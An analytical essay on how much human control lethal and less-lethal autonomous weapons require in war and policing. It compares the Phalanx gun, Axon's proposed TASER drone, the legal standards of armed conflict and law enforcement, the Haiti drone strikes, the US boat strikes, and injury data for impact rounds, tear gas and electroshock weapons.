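# Human control of lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in military and police use

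## The question and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Navy has had one in service on its warships since 1980, after trials at sea in 1977. Governments have argued for more than a decade over how much human control such weapons need, mainly in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts meeting under the treaty reached consensus on 4 September 2026 on elements for a possible agreement, according to a UN transcript. In November the treaty's members gave the group two more years and, as the Turkish news outlet Anews reported, left open whether the result will be legally binding.

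Those talks concern war, but police forces also have robots and drones, and a few American ones have asked for permission to use force with them. Some of that force would be lethal, meaning intended or likely to kill, and some would come from less-lethal weapons. These weapons, such as electroshock devices, tear gas and impact rounds, are meant to stop or incapacitate a person with a lower risk of death. Manufacturers and legislators often call them "non-lethal". Anyone drafting a rule that covers all these uses has to decide whether the human control it requires should depend on the harm a weapon does, who uses it, both, or neither.

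### Two weapons

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry to shoot at missiles that have got past the rest of the fleet's defences. It also shoots at aircraft, and it fires 4,500 rounds a minute. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes the gun as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment (checking whether the target is gone). When it runs this way, no sailor has to approve the shot.

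In June 2022 Axon (2022), which makes the TASER electroshock weapon, announced that it had begun developing the other weapon, a small drone that could incapacitate a gunman within 60 seconds. Schools would keep the drones in ceiling housings much like smoke detectors. Fortune (2022) described a company concept video in which a teacher presses a panic button and a trained pilot somewhere else flies the drone to the gunman. Software would help the pilot aim, but every decision to use force would belong to an authenticated human operator who had accepted legal and moral responsibility for it. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the announcement, and Police Magazine reported that Axon had paused the project.

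The gun that can destroy an aircraft needs nobody's approval to fire, while the dart meant to incapacitate a person without killing him needs an accountable person behind each shot. It seems backwards to demand more human control of the dart than of the gun, so why would anyone do it?

The question is hard to answer because the two cases differ in almost every respect. The gun is usually fired at a missile over open sea, and the dart at a person in a school corridor full of children. A missile may leave too little time for anyone to approve the shot. The gun is used by a navy and the dart by a police force or a school, under different bodies of law on force. Any one of these differences, or several together, could justify the gap in control.

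The Phalanx itself offers a cleaner comparison, because one navy applies two standards of control to the same gun. According to an archived U.S. Navy page, the gun engages missiles and aircraft automatically, but its newer version uses a "man-in-the-loop" system against small fast boats, helicopters and other threats close to shore. Neither the severity of the weapon nor the identity of the user can explain the difference. The page gives no reason for it, but a plausible one is that a small boat may turn out to be carrying civilians, while an anti-ship missile carries no one. Even so, the Navy's distinction is not simply between people and objects, since the aircraft that the gun engages automatically may well have a crew.

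### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one application of force by a weapon to one target. It can be divided into six steps. A sensor detects something. The system or a person identifies it, then selects it as the target from everything in view. The system or a person decides whether to apply force. The weapon fires. It stops when the target is gone or a person calls it off.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* gives a longer, official list of the gun's functions: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, track, firing, target destruction, kill assessment, cease fire. None of them is called a decision. The gun goes from threat evaluation through tracking straight to firing because people decided beforehand, when they set its criteria and switched it on, what would count as a reason to shoot.

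Three phrases describe where a person stands in this sequence:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each use of force before it happens.
- **Human on the loop:** the system can apply force by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system applies force with no person able to step in at that moment.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
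|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person or system | System | System |
| Identify | Person or system | System | System |
| Select | Person, or system proposes and person confirms | System | System |
| Decide | Person, every time | System, on criteria people set earlier; person can veto | System, on criteria people set earlier |
| Fire | Only after approval | System, unless the person has stopped it | System |
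| Stop | Person or system | Person or system | System only |

The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire unless the person acts, whereas one with a human on the loop fires unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nothing the person does makes a difference, at least until the engagement is over.

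The value of having a human on the loop is therefore limited by the time they have to intervene. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so continuous fire would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. If a supervisor takes three seconds to recognise a mistake, the gun will already have fired about 225 rounds.

People can be out of the loop even if they set up the attack. The Israeli-made Harpy is a drone that can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for a radar signal that matches its onboard library of enemy radars, and then home in on the source and attack it. People build the library and choose the area, but they do not choose the particular radar and may not know when or where the attack will come. The crew are on the loop if they can still call the Harpy off and out of it if they cannot, but the Harpy is an autonomous weapon either way. Likewise,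 under the UN experts' working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system is not excluded from the definition just because an operator sets the target's parameters in advance.

Selection is the step where the boundary becomes unclear, because people can select several targets as a group. A statement in the expert group's 2026 session, recorded in a United Nations transcript, set out how the group understood this. Personnel make the selection if they have themselves determined the group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system a category and it works out which objects in that category to attack, the system makes the selection. For example, a person who specifies "those four trucks on the bridge" has selected the targets, while a person who enters "any truck of this type in the valley" has left the selection to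 the system.

States have also argued over whether a definition should include identifying a target. The chair's 2025 text described weapons that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will, a civil-society group that follows the talks, called the missing word "identify" one of the most debated issues of the week in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word was back in the next draft, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Each verb joined by "and" adds a condition, so a definition with three verbs, read literally, could leave out a weapon that selects among objects a person has identified and then fires by itself. This is one reason to write a rule around selecting and engaging, as the definition at the head of this section does.

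### Moving and firing are separate

Much of the confusion about armed drones comes from using "autonomous" to describe how they fly. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 survey of the field by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a range of autonomy. At one end, an operator steers the robot remotely, perhaps with software that prevents collisions. Further along, the operator sends it to a location and watches, ready to take over. At the far end, the robot patrols unsupervised. The survey adds that one robot can sit at different points on this range for different tasks. This matters for weapons because a drone can fly itself across a city even if only its pilot can release a weapon.

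Such a drone is a remotely operated weapon, not an autonomous one, because a distant person aims and fires it, even if it moves or flies by itself. Axon's proposal fits this description, even with aiming software, as long as the software only steadies the pilot's aim and the pilot chooses the person and fires. Military definitions draw the same distinction. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the US directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, so a weapon that only guides itself does not count.

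Police drones that fly themselves are already common. In Fresno, California, officers send drones from rooftop docks to emergency calls. The drones can fly autonomously, and one trained pilot can run several, according to Fenley, in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. They carry infrared cameras and play recorded announcements. Skydio, a large American maker of such drones, has more than 1,500 public-safety customers by Axon's count, as reported by Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S., Canada*. Axon is also the company that proposed the TASER drone. A rule covering all drones that fly themselves would include thousands that only carry cameras, but it would exclude the Phalanx, which is fixed to a ship's deck.

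As far as published accounts show, no police force has used a weapon that chose its own human target. A survey by Isaacs and colleagues found that police rarely use robots for force of any kind. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman after negotiations failed, and sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a hostage-taker. Police abroad have used robots fitted with electroshock devices, pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. The survey does not describe any of these robots as choosing its target. This is decent evidence but not proof, because the survey is three years old and mostly American, and a force that had let software choose a target might not announce it. Even for military attacks, Anews notes, public information does not always establish how much humans were involved.

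### Four combinations, and what they leave out

Two kinds of user and two levels of harm give four combinations.

Most of the writing on autonomous weapons is about lethal weapons in military use. An example of less-lethal military use would be soldiers at the gate of a base turning back a crowd with tear gas fired from a robot. The UN draft touches on this by keeping a lethal autonomous weapon within its definition even if its use only injures people or damages objects. It is less clear whether that wording covers a weapon built solely to stun.

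The Dallas case is an example of lethal use by police. San Francisco approved a policy in 2022 that allowed its police to use robots to kill, then revoked it after a public backlash. The TASER drone is an example of a less-lethal police weapon, and interest in such drones continued after Axon paused the project. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) announced a bill for a federal pilot programme on police drones with "non-lethal devices", for emergencies such as active shootings and hostage-takings.

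The grid has no place for anti-materiel use, which is force aimed at objects such as missiles, drones or vehicles rather than at people. A military example is the Phalanx firing at a missile. Police may soon use such force against drones. According to Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy*, a 2026 Indiana law sets up a statewide system for countering unlawful drones, but it takes effect only once federal law lets state and local agencies act, and it limits them to federally approved tactics. Force aimed at an object can still harm people in or under it, such as the crew of a radar that a Harpy homes in on.

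Private operators are also missing from the question. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, using drones designed to swarm, distract and crash into a gunman and to shoot irritants at him. This account comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the idea. A rule that names only armies and police forces would not cover a school's contractor.

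Positions differ on what to prohibit. The EFF wants to bar police drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, whether by bullet or pepper spray. sUAS News' *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings* (2022), an opinion piece in favour of school drones, would allow pepper spray but insists that a security drone outside the military must never be able to kill. Former members of Axon's ethics board said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that drones deploying force should never be autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) bases its rules first on the target, and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limit the others to attacking objects that are military by nature. It also calls the UN experts' definition workable and, in the ICRC working paper, urges states not to narrow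 it.

For someone drafting a single rule, there are four possible answers:

1. **One standard for all:** every weapon needs the same minimum of human control, whatever harm it does and whoever uses it.
2. **A standard graded by harm:** the more severe the injury a weapon is likely to cause, the more human control it needs.
3. **A standard graded by user:** soldiers, police and private guards each have their own required level of control, whichever weapon they use.
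4. **A standard graded by several factors together:** the required control depends on harm and user in combination with other facts, such as whether the target is a person, who else is nearby and how much time there is to decide.

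## Deciding whether the rules of war or of policing apply

A rule that sets one level of human control for soldiers and another for police does not account for how often their work overlaps. Soldiers search cars, guard borders and break up riots, and police officers sometimes fight rebels. The international rules on force therefore depend on the situation, not on whether a soldier or a police officer is using it, so the same soldier can come under different rules in a single day. Armed-conflict rules, also called international humanitarian law, govern attacks in war. Law-enforcement rules, which come from human-rights law and domestic law, govern force used outside the fighting.

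### Which rules govern a use of force

The rules of war apply only in an armed conflict. Any use of armed force between two states counts as one. Violence between a state and an armed group counts only if it is intense and the group is organised. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out that test in the Tadić case in 1995. Riots and isolated shootings do not meet it.

Even during a war, the rules of war cover only the fighting. Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of autonomous weapons for the Geneva Academy, that law-enforcement standards govern all of a state's other uses of power, and that these standards should be interpreted in light of the rules of war.

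Suppose a soldier in a war zone is checking cars and a driver speeds up instead of stopping. If the driver is a civilian who misread the signal, law-enforcement rules apply and the soldier may shoot only to protect life. If the driver is an enemy fighter with a bomb in the boot, the rules of war apply. The soldier has a few seconds to work out which it is, and watching through the camera of a remotely operated gun does not make this easier.

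Police can come under the rules of war. Those rules treat police officers as civilians, whom the enemy may not attack, unless the state has made them part of its armed forces or they join the fighting. Once they join it, the enemy may shoot at them, and the rules of war govern how they shoot back.

This boundary also limits the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) points out that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The convention's members extended it to civil wars in 2001 but left such disturbances out. Unless states give a new protocol a wider scope, its rules for a soldier using a weapon in battle would not apply when the same soldier used that weapon at a riot.

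### What law-enforcement rules allow

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) is the main international text on police use of force. It allows officers to use force only if non-violent means have failed or have no prospect of working. When force is unavoidable, officers must use it with restraint, in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate aim, and must minimise injury.

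The conditions for firing at a person are stricter. Officers may do so only to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to stop a person who presents such a danger and is resisting arrest or escaping. Less extreme means must also be insufficient. Intentional killing must also be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to heed it, unless that would endanger someone or be pointless. A public emergency does not excuse departing from any of these rules. A footnote extends the principles to soldiers wherever military authorities exercise police powers.

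The principles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. The principles mention firearms but not robots. Brehm reads the underlying limit as applying to any potentially lethal force, although she acknowledges some debate about exactly how grave or imminent the threat must be.

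In McCann v United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether these duties cover the planning of an operation as well as the decision to fire. In March 1988 British special-forces soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The three were unarmed, had no detonator on them and had left no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border instead of stopping them, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties. The court also found that the soldiers automatically shot to kill, without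 the caution it expected of law-enforcement personnel even when facing suspected terrorists.

The court applied police standards even though the men who fired were soldiers. Each soldier was a human in the loop who made his own decision in good faith, but the state still broke the law because of what others had told him. A rule that regulates only the final approval would not cover that kind of failure. An operator who approves a strike because software has labelled someone a gunman could be in the same position.

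American constitutional law requires less. Tennessee v. Garner (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot a fifteen-year-old boy climbing a fence after a burglary, though the officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They must also warn him where feasible. In Graham v. Connor (1989), police had injured a diabetic man who hurried out of a shop while seeking juice for an insulin reaction. The Court said judges should ask whether force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, allowing for split-second judgements. They should consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

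Reasonableness is a looser test than strict unavoidability, because an officer can satisfy it even if a gentler option would also have worked. The Constitution also imposes weaker requirements on the people who plan an operation. In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the events leading up to a shooting and not just the moment of threat, but left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. States can be stricter, and since 2020 California has allowed deadly force only when necessary. A rule on armed robots that referred only to "the law on police force" would therefore impose different requirements in Tennessee and England.

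### What armed-conflict rules allow

The three main rules for attacks in battle bind the parties in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality in war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, to warn civilians when circumstances permit, and to call off an attack once it turns out to be unlawful.

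None of this obliges a soldier to warn an enemy fighter before shooting him. It is disputed whether the soldier must capture him when that would be easy. In 2009 the Red Cross issued guidance, which Brehm follows, that attackers should cause no more death or injury than their military purpose actually requires. But some military lawyers reject the idea that this creates a duty to capture.

### One man on a roof

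In a hypothetical case, a man with a rifle is on a flat roof and two bystanders are in the street below. A drone overhead carries a small explosive charge. Detonating it would almost certainly kill the man and would give each bystander an even chance of dying, so the expected number of bystander deaths is one.

In a battle, the operator or commander would reason like this:

1. **Is he a lawful target?** If he is an enemy fighter, yes, even if he is doing nothing at the moment. If there is doubt, they must treat him as a civilian.
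2. **What civilian harm should they expect?** One death. The man's own death does not go on the scale.
3. **What is the military advantage?** It is large if he is a sniper stopping a company from crossing a bridge, and small if he is a bored lookout.
4. **Is the harm excessive?** The law gives no exchange rate. A commander could plausibly accept the risk to stop the sniper, but hardly to remove the lookout.
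5. **Is there a feasible way to spare the bystanders?** If they are about to walk on, or a marksman could hit the man without endangering them, the attackers have to wait or use the marksman.

A police commander has to start somewhere else:

1. **What is he doing?** Holding a rifle is not enough. He has to pose a threat to life.
2. **Would anything less work?** Officers might clear the street, talk to him or use a less-lethal weapon.
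3. **Is the harm to him proportionate to the threat he poses?** It is if he is about to fire on a crowd. If he is only shooting out streetlights, and nobody is in danger, it is not, even if nothing else would make him stop.
4. **Can officers warn him?** They must, unless the warning would itself put someone at risk or be pointless.
5. **What happens to the bystanders?** The police are there to protect them. They have to plan the operation to minimise the danger to them and to the suspect, and a charge with an even chance of killing each bystander would be extremely hard to defend.

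Force that endangers innocent people is extremely hard to justify under human rights law, but not impossible. Finogenov v Russia (2011) concerned the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, which security forces ended by pumping in a gas. More than 120 hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas because the hostage-takers were threatening to blow up hundreds of people, but it found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue poorly.

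Small changes to the facts on the roof can alter one answer and leave the other alone.

| Change in the facts | In battle | In policing |
|---|---|---|
| He is asleep beside the rifle | An enemy fighter is still a lawful target | Officers may arrest him, not shoot him |
| He drops the rifle and surrenders | Nobody may attack him | Nobody may shoot him |
| He is a resident guarding his home from looters | He is a civilian and not a target | Officers may shoot only if he threatens life |
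| He aims at the people below | If he is a fighter, he was already a target | Officers may shoot if nothing less will stop him |

### Targeting by category and by conduct

The rules of war allow an attack on the sleeping man because he belongs to an army. An army acts as a body, and any member may have orders to attack tomorrow, so the rules use membership as a proxy for the threat he poses. His guilt or innocence is irrelevant. Police deal with people whom the state must protect, including suspects, and a court can decide later what those people have done. Brehm calls the wartime approach "categorical" and contrasts it with the duty in law enforcement to fit force to the individual.

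She therefore sets different requirements for human control. Outside the fighting, people must be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force. In battle, they must keep active control over every attack and limit it in space and time, so that they can react if circumstances change. This standard is also strict, but it leaves more room for automation because one attack can contain many engagements. For example, a military commander could release twenty drones against a tank column as one attack without approving each hit, but a police commander could not do the same against a crowd.

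The best argument for the stricter police rule is that some judgments about using force can only be made at the time. People can specify a category of target for a machine in advance, such as a radar signal or a type of tank, but they cannot decide in advance whether a particular man is about to shoot or whether another minute of talking would calm him. If no person makes that judgment at the time, it is left to software.

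In war, however, whether someone may be attacked often depends on conduct as well. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while he takes part, and a fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains it. In many civil wars nobody wears a uniform. A soldier facing these people has to make much the same judgement as a police officer. Under the argument from timing, a person would have to decide in these cases too, so the argument does not support a blanket exemption for armies.

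Someone could also accept that force must fit the individual but deny that a human must make that judgment. Software might one day interpret a gunman's movements better than a frightened officer does. Part of the reply is that the Basic Principles impose their duties on officials, who must report what they did and can face criminal charges. UN human-rights experts add an argument from dignity. But accountability does not by itself require a person behind each shot, because superiors could report and stand trial for a machine they had deployed. A better reason for requiring one is that the principles protect officers who refuse an order to use unlawful force, and without a human in the loop, nobody at the scene of the shooting could refuse.

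Law-enforcement situations justify stricter human control, whether soldiers or police are using the weapon, because the decision to use force depends on a person's conduct rather than the category they belong to. A soldier facing a riot therefore needs the stricter rule, while a police officer bringing down a drone with nobody aboard over an empty field may not, because there is nobody whose conduct the officer has to judge.

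### Tear gas and expanding bullets

Police may use some weapons that armies may not use in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids tear gas and other riot-control agents as a method of warfare but permits them for law enforcement. Soldiers under a gas attack cannot easily tell tear gas from nerve gas and might retaliate with something deadly. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people out of shelter and into gunfire.

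Expanding bullets flatten when they hit a body and make a wider wound. States renounced them in the Hague Declaration of 1899, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes their use in armed conflict a war crime. Many police forces issue them nonetheless, because they are less likely to pass through an attacker and hit someone behind him, and they may stop him sooner.

The United States does not fully accept either prohibition. It never joined the 1899 declaration, and the Pentagon's law of war manual does not treat expanding bullets as unlawful in themselves. A 1975 executive order allows tear gas in war only for certain defensive uses, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war.

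These rules make it difficult to rank weapons by severity and add human control at each step. The soldiers at the base gate, for example, may use their tear-gas robot on a crowd of protesters if the law-enforcement conditions hold. If the crowd is made up of enemy fighters storming the gate, the soldiers may not use the gas, though they may use a machine gun. Ranked by harm, the gas would be the safer weapon to automate in both cases. But a robot that released it without human approval would have to distinguish protesters from enemy fighters. Brehm therefore wants people to keep enough control to work out in time which rules govern a use of force, and to change the operation if different rules come to apply.

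### Haiti's explosive drones

Since March 2025, Haitian security forces and private contractors have used small drones loaded with explosives against gangs in Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) reports that the strikes killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not members of any criminal group. A government task force runs the campaign with support from Vectus Global, former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince's company. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police.

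The latest UN figures cover all armed violence from July to September 2026, so they do not continue the same series. Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* reports that the UN office in Haiti counted 1,167 people killed and 459 injured. More than half were victims of ground or air operations by security forces, some of them supported by a private company's drones. Over 16 per cent of the victims of the security forces' operations had no association with gangs. The UN attributed at least four deaths to explosive drones, but the broadcaster's article does not make clear whether that figure covers everyone the drones killed or only people outside the gangs.

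Gang members and relatives of the dead put the civilian toll much higher, in the hundreds, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the Human Rights Watch figure is a minimum and depends on who decided which of the dead were gang members.

Most outside observers apply law-enforcement rules. Human Rights Watch says many of the strikes appear to be unlawful killings, since officials have not pointed to any threat to life that would justify them. Arab News' *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as* reports that the UN rights office wants all national and foreign forces in Haiti, including the more than 2,000 soldiers El Salvador sent in late October, to follow human-rights law and use lethal force only as a last resort. The government's position is harder to find. The prime minister, the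 police and Vectus did not answer Human Rights Watch, and Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and "under what legal framework".

There is a reasonable case for applying the rules of war to Haiti's gangs. They hold about 90 per cent of the capital and killed nearly 6,000 people in 2025, according to UN figures cited by IntelliNews. That looks like intense violence, and groups that can hold a city must have some organisation. If this is an armed conflict, Haitian forces may attack the gangs' fighters because they are fighters.

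The choice of rules can determine whether a strike is lawful. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos in which drones attack vehicles and people. Some of the people are armed, but none appears to pose an imminent threat to life. The strikes are therefore unlawful under law-enforcement rules, though those on fighters could be lawful under armed-conflict rules.

Which rules apply matters less for the attack of 20 September 2025, when a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was preparing to give presents to children. It killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. The gang leader might have been a lawful target in war. But anyone who knew about the event would have expected children there, and the duty of precaution would have called for waiting.

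The drones send live video to operators who control both the flight and the weapon, so they are remotely operated, not autonomous. A rule that only required a person to approve each engagement would therefore have changed nothing. Law-enforcement rules also required the operators to judge what threat each person posed and whether the police could have arrested him. The deaths then needed an independent investigation, and IntelliNews reports that the UN office had seen no indication of one. On Brehm's view, law-enforcement rules would prohibit the government from replacing the operators with software that selected its own targets. Armed-conflict rules might allow it within a tightly bounded attack.

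### The boat strikes

US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025, saying it carried drugs, and later attacked other boats there and in the Pacific. Human Rights Watch's *United States* (2026) reports that the attacks had killed 227 people after a year.

The Trump administration says armed-conflict rules apply to the strikes. It told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict (one against an armed group, not a state) with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. It called the suspected smugglers unlawful combatants. Human Rights Watch rejects this and calls the strikes extrajudicial killings.

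The administration can point out that the cartels are armed and organised, and that illegal drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But the legal test depends on armed violence between the two sides, and the cartels were not fighting US forces when the strikes began. Drug deaths, however numerous, are not attacks under that test, and putting a group on a terrorist list does not start a war with it. The administration has also argued that the strikes are not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits undeclared wars, partly because the boats could hardly endanger American personnel. That argument does not strictly contradict its claim of an armed conflict, because the statute uses its own definition. Still, it is difficult to see intense fighting when only one side is shooting. The case for armed-conflict rules is much weaker here than in Haiti.

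Law-enforcement rules prohibit targeting a suspected smuggler who threatens nobody's life with lethal force. The US Coast Guard has an established alternative, in which marksmen in helicopters fire warning shots and then shoot out a smuggling boat's engines so that a crew can board it and make arrests.

Even if the rules of war applied, they would not automatically make every strike by the administration lawful. The first attack on 2 September left two survivors in the water, and a second strike killed them. The White House confirmed that an admiral had ordered the second strike and defended it as a way to make sure the boat was destroyed. The rules of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so if the two survivors had stopped, the second strike was unlawful under those rules as well as the rules of policing.

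If the administration is right that it is at war, its forces could attack boats because they belong to a certain category, and it could argue for letting software identify those boats. If it is wrong, having a person carefully review and approve each strike cannot make the killings lawful.

A rule that allows less human control in war than in policing gives governments a reason to describe police work as war. To limit this, drafters could make the law-enforcement standard the default. Forces could depart from it only after a named official had recorded the grounds for concluding that an armed conflict existed and that the planned use of force was part of it.

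## Classifying a weapon by the harm it does

Once a drafter knows which body of law applies, the next decision is how to classify the weapon. Weapons do not fall cleanly into lethal and non-lethal groups, even under the official definitions of "non-lethal", so a rule that requires a person's approval only for lethal weapons would not work.

### Two official definitions

The US Department of Defense defines non-lethal weapons in *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), better known as Directive 3000.03E. They are weapons explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The definition depends on a weapon's design and usual use, and sets no maximum death rate. The Department acknowledges that these weapons can still kill and are not intended to eliminate that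 risk. It requires developers to study a weapon's effects on the human body before troops use it.

The directive also provides that having a non-lethal weapon available creates neither a duty to use it nor a higher standard for using force. Without that clause, a commander might worry that issuing stun guns would make it harder to justify using rifles. The law on policing, however, already imposes something close to a duty to use available non-lethal weapons, since officers may fire at a person only if less extreme means are insufficient.

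The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) instead avoids the term "non-lethal" and defines a less-lethal weapon as one with a lower risk of causing death or serious injury than a firearm when used in expected or reasonably foreseeable ways. For each weapon, it then sets out when use may be lawful and when it probably is not. Under the guidance, officers should generally fire impact rounds only at a violent individual who poses an imminent threat of injury, and should aim at the lower abdomen or legs because a round that hits the face can blind or kill.

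Much of the safety of less-lethal weapons comes from the officer, who has to aim low, keep his distance and notice when the person in front of him is a child or is standing at the top of a staircase. If software takes over those choices, the safety record of the human-operated weapon is little evidence of how safe the automated one will be. This is a problem for anyone who wants to automate less-lethal weapons because they are safer.

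Lethal weapons are also less deadly than their name suggests. Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis estimated in 2003 that about 35 per cent of people hit by firearms in combat die, compared with 20 per cent for shells and 10 per cent for grenades. The gas used in the Moscow theatre siege was meant to incapacitate, but it killed roughly one hostage in seven, a higher proportion than for grenades.

### Injury figures and their denominators

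The best-known evidence on impact rounds is a 2017 systematic review by Rohini Haar, an emergency physician, and colleagues. They searched the medical literature from 1990 onwards for injuries from rubber bullets, beanbag rounds and similar projectiles in crowd control, and found 26 usable studies covering 1,984 injured people. Of these people, 53 died (just under 3 per cent) and 300 of the survivors were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck caused about half the deaths and more than 80 per cent of the disabilities.

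The review's death rate is a share of the people whose injuries appeared in a published report. It excludes people who went home with a bruise and rounds that missed, so it does not show that 3% of shots kill.

Security forces in Northern Ireland fired around 125,000 rubber and plastic bullets from 1970 onwards, killing 17 people, or roughly one for every 7,400 rounds. The death rate in Haar's review is about 200 times higher. The weapons differed, but most of the gap is probably because the review's rate is per injured patient and the Northern Ireland rate is per round fired.

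Haar and colleagues also reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray from 11 countries. Among 5,131 people with injuries, two died and 58 had permanent disabilities, and about 9 per cent of the recorded injuries were severe. The denominator is again injured people rather than everyone exposed. Hout and colleagues (2014) had a better denominator for tear gas, because the US Army exposes its recruits to it in training. In a group of 6,723 recruits, the risk of an acute respiratory illness was about 2.4 times as high after the exposure as before. But recruits are young and fit, and the army lets them leave the room, so a protester with asthma may fare much worse.

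A 2023 follow-up by Haar and two human-rights organisations, *Lethal in Disguise 2*, counted more than 119,000 people injured by chemical irritants since 2015 and about 2,000 injured by impact rounds. These totals don't measure the relative danger of the two weapons, because one gas canister can affect a whole street and most irritant injuries are minor.

For electroshock weapons, the figures vary even more with the method. Bozeman and colleagues (2009) followed 1,201 people on whom six American police agencies had used the weapons. Three had significant injuries, two of them head injuries from falls. Two others died in custody, but medical examiners did not attribute either death to the weapon. These figures are close to true rates per use, since the researchers began with everyone the police had shocked. But the sample is too small to measure a rare event. With no attributed deaths among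 1,201 people, the true death rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about one in 400.

Baliatsas and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of electroshock weapons in 2021 and judged the health risk to be low. However, most of the studies had methodological weaknesses, and many tested healthy volunteers, whereas the people police shock are often drunk, drugged, ill or exhausted from struggling.

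Reuters reporters instead started from deaths, and by 2017 they had found 1,005 people in the United States who died after police used a TASER on them, usually along with other force. They obtained autopsy findings for 712, and in 153 of those the examiner named the weapon as a cause or contributing factor. Calculating the risk per use requires knowing how often police fired the weapon. If they had fired it three million times, a number chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about one in 20,000 using the 153 deaths and one in 3,000 using all 1,005. Records of "use" can also mislead, because police in England and Wales count pointing a TASER at someone as a use, and they don't fire it in roughly nine out of ten recorded uses.

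### Two uses a year against two thousand

A weapon that rarely kills can still kill more people in total than a deadlier one if police use it far more often. This comparison uses only invented inputs.

| | Lethal system | Less-lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 2 | 2,000 |
| Chance that one use kills | 80% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 1.6 | 2 |
| Chance that one use permanently disables | 10% | 1% |
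| Expected permanent disabilities a year | 0.2 | 20 |

A single use of the lethal system is 800 times as likely to kill as a single use of the less-lethal one, yet the less-lethal system causes more deaths over the year and a hundred times as many disabilities. The result for deaths depends heavily on the 0.1 per cent death rate for less-lethal uses. If that rate were one in 1,250, the two systems would cause the same number of deaths.

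The real rate may well be lower. At the Northern Ireland rate, 2,000 rounds would cause about 0.27 deaths a year, and it would take nearly 12,000 rounds to cause as many deaths as the lethal system. But Haar's review also found between five and six permanent disabilities for every death. If that ratio held, those 2,000 rounds would also disable about 1.5 people a year, for a total of about 1.8 dead or disabled, the same as for the lethal system. This estimate is crude because it combines two sources on different weapons, but it is enough to show that frequency of use can't be ignored.

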